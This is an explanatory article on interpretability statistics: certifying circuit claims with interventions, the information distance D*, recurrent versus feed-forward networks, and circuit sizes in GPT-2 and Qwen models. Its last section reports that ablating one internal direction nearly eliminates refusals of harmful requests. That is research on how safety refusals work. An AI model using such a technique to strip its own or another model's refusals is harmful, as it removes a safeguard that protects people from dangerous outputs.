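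Having several correct explanations may also be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If two explanations both allow an engineer to predict and control a network, the choice between them may not matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides some support for this view. It found structurally different circuits that performed the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the alternative circuits it found were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers cannot assume that such differences are harmless.

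The specification "There must be a match under which the network adds the two digits" is still satisfied if other matches exist, but "The network must use no other method" is not. Méloux and colleagues' counts suggest that a requirement like the second would be very hard to confirm even for a tiny network.

### How much evidence a claim needs

He and colleagues ask a narrower question in the preprint that also describes feed-forward counterparts of recurrent networks. They start with a definite claim about a network's mechanism, such as "replacing the activity of these three units gives the predicted answer more than 90% of the time", and calculate how many experiments are needed to establish it.

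Some possible mechanisms would make this claim false. The information distance, D*, measures how easily experiments can distinguish the actual mechanism from the closest of these:

D* = average evidence per trial against the closest falsifying mechanism, under the best plan of experiments

The evidence from one trial is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the result under the actual mechanism divided by its probability under the falsifying one. "Closest" means the falsifying mechanism for which this average is smallest. If α is the greatest acceptable chance of asserting the claim when it is false, then

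minimum average number of trials = log(1/α) / D*

For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the check takes log(20)/0.01, or about 300, interventions. The results have to become roughly 20 times as probable under the actual mechanism as under the closest falsifying one. The logarithm of that ratio therefore has to reach about 3, and each intervention adds 0.01 to it on average.

A D* of about 0.01 arises, for example, when the three units in the claim succeed 94% of the time:

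0.94 × log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.010

If they succeed only 92% of the time, D* drops to about 0.0024 and the minimum rises to about 1,260. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes the minimum needed to establish the claim about four times as large.

He and colleagues prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as α becomes very small. At α = 0.05, their procedure for claims about circuits needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum. Testing a fixed batch of prompts, the usual practice, takes less work but is less reliable. It accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

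### When no number of tests is enough

If D* is zero, more trials do not help. A procedure that asserts a claim at most 5% of the time when it is false will also assert it at most 5% of the time when it is true. This happens, for instance, when input-output tests are the only evidence for whether a network checks divisibility by 4 with the sum or the table. Every result is equally probable under both methods, so the evidence is log(1), which is zero.

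He and colleagues construct a less obvious example from two networks with four on-off units each. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly 78% to 85% of the time. The other network is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit turns on at random, and each later unit copies the one before it with a probability of 69.7%.

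The experimenter sets the first unit, lets the network update twice, and reads an output. In the chain, the output is the third unit, which the signal reaches after two copies. It equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong:

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578

In the recurrent network, the output is the first unit. That unit's starting value returns to it through each of the other three units. The starting value of every other unit reaches the first unit by two routes and cancels out. The output therefore equals the input unless an odd number of the four calculations along the way go wrong, and the probability that it equals the input is again about 0.578.

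The two networks nevertheless differ in integrated information, a measure of how much a system's influence on its own states depends on the connections between its parts. One contested theory identifies this quantity with consciousness. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of it and the chain has zero. Because both networks have the same input-output probabilities, D* is zero for the claim that the recurrent network has integrated information.

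In general, the feed-forward counterpart of a recurrent network has a separate layer of units for each moment in time, and its outputs match the recurrent network's only at the chosen delay. In the four-unit example, reading the outputs after one update or three would reveal a difference. Recording a single inner unit after the first update also gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials.

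Recording only part of a system's internal activity can fail to distinguish between mechanisms, just as input-output tests can. If an experimenter records only three of the four units in the recurrent network, over a single update, mechanisms that differ by as much as 1.13 bits of integrated information can produce identical recordings. The largest possible integrated information for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits.

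### Equal accuracy with different circuits

He et al. apply the same theory to circuits but define them by a different test from that of Méloux et al. He et al. make interchange interventions on a set of parts and count how often the network gives the answer the source input requires. The circuit size is the number of parts in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

Researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to output whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far was odd or even. To test a set of units, they fed the network three bits, such as 110, replaced those units' activity with their activity after 100, and then fed it 010. If those units encode whether the count so far is odd or even, the network should output "even", the correct output for 100010, instead of "odd", the correct output for 110010.

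The researchers also studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and five models with the same architecture that differed only in their random seeds. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer. Each of these six models has 144 heads. The table uses a threshold of 90% and includes three larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that had to recall the capitals of countries.

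| Networks | Accuracy on the task | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 3 heads |
| Five models with the GPT-2 small architecture | 98.9% to 99.8% | 2 heads in each |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | at least 99.9% | 3 heads |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | at least 99.9% | 2 heads |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | at least 99.9% | 3 heads |

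These sizes depend partly on the threshold. GPT-2 small's best three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, so at a threshold of 91% it would have needed four. At 95%, two of the five models that differed only in seed needed three heads instead of two. But GPT-2 small's best pair of heads succeeded only 46.6% of the time, compared with at least 90.5% for the best pair in each of the other five models, so the choice of threshold doesn't fully explain the difference between GPT-2 small and the others.

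Because GPT-2 small was close to the threshold, establishing that three heads were enough also took many interventions, a median of about 94,000. In one of the other models, whose best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time, establishing that two were enough took 391.

The researchers could calculate the right answers in advance for the small networks and the GPT-2 models. They then tried the method on seven language models for which they could not do this, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights and up to three tasks for each model. Before each test, they recorded the claim that at most a certain number of heads were sufficient at a certain threshold, and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases. The other three claims remain open, because failing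 to certify a claim doesn't show that it is false.

A single successful set shows that a few heads are sufficient, but showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller one. This took about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions when the researchers had to rule out all pairs. They established both claims, and so knew the exact circuit size, for six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

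### From a circuit to an algorithm or a reason

The certificates establish that a small set of parts carries the information that determines the answer. In the sentences about Mary and John, replacing the output of the right heads at the last word makes the model assign a higher probability to the other name. This does not show how the earlier layers identified the repeated name. Similarly, finding units that carry the remainder in the divisibility task would not show whether the network had looked up the remainder or calculated it.

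To certify an algorithm, the developer would have to turn it into claims about interventions, such as what happens to the answer when the contribution of the tens digit changes. This is possible, but a certificate for the swaps would still depend on the chosen mapping. He and colleagues note that their method needs only a series of successes and failures, so it would also work for variables spread across many units. With a flexible enough mapping, it could certify that an untrained language model passes Sutter and colleagues' test. That certificate would be statistically correct but would not show that the model uses the algorithm.

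He and colleagues also examined why models refuse harmful requests. Earlier work had found that refusal seems to depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity. They certified in five models, with 120 to 200 trials each, that removing one such direction largely stops refusals. The models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests before the change and at most 1.4% afterwards. When they instead added a direction, the models refused at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

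This is strong evidence about what controls refusal inside these models, but it does not establish why they refuse. One model might estimate how much harm an answer could do, while another reacts to alarming words. If both recorded the result along the same direction, removing that direction would stop refusals in both. A developer could get evidence about which kind of model they have by asking it how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" should be more likely to refuse, so for this claim D* is above zero even for someone who sees only the model's answers.
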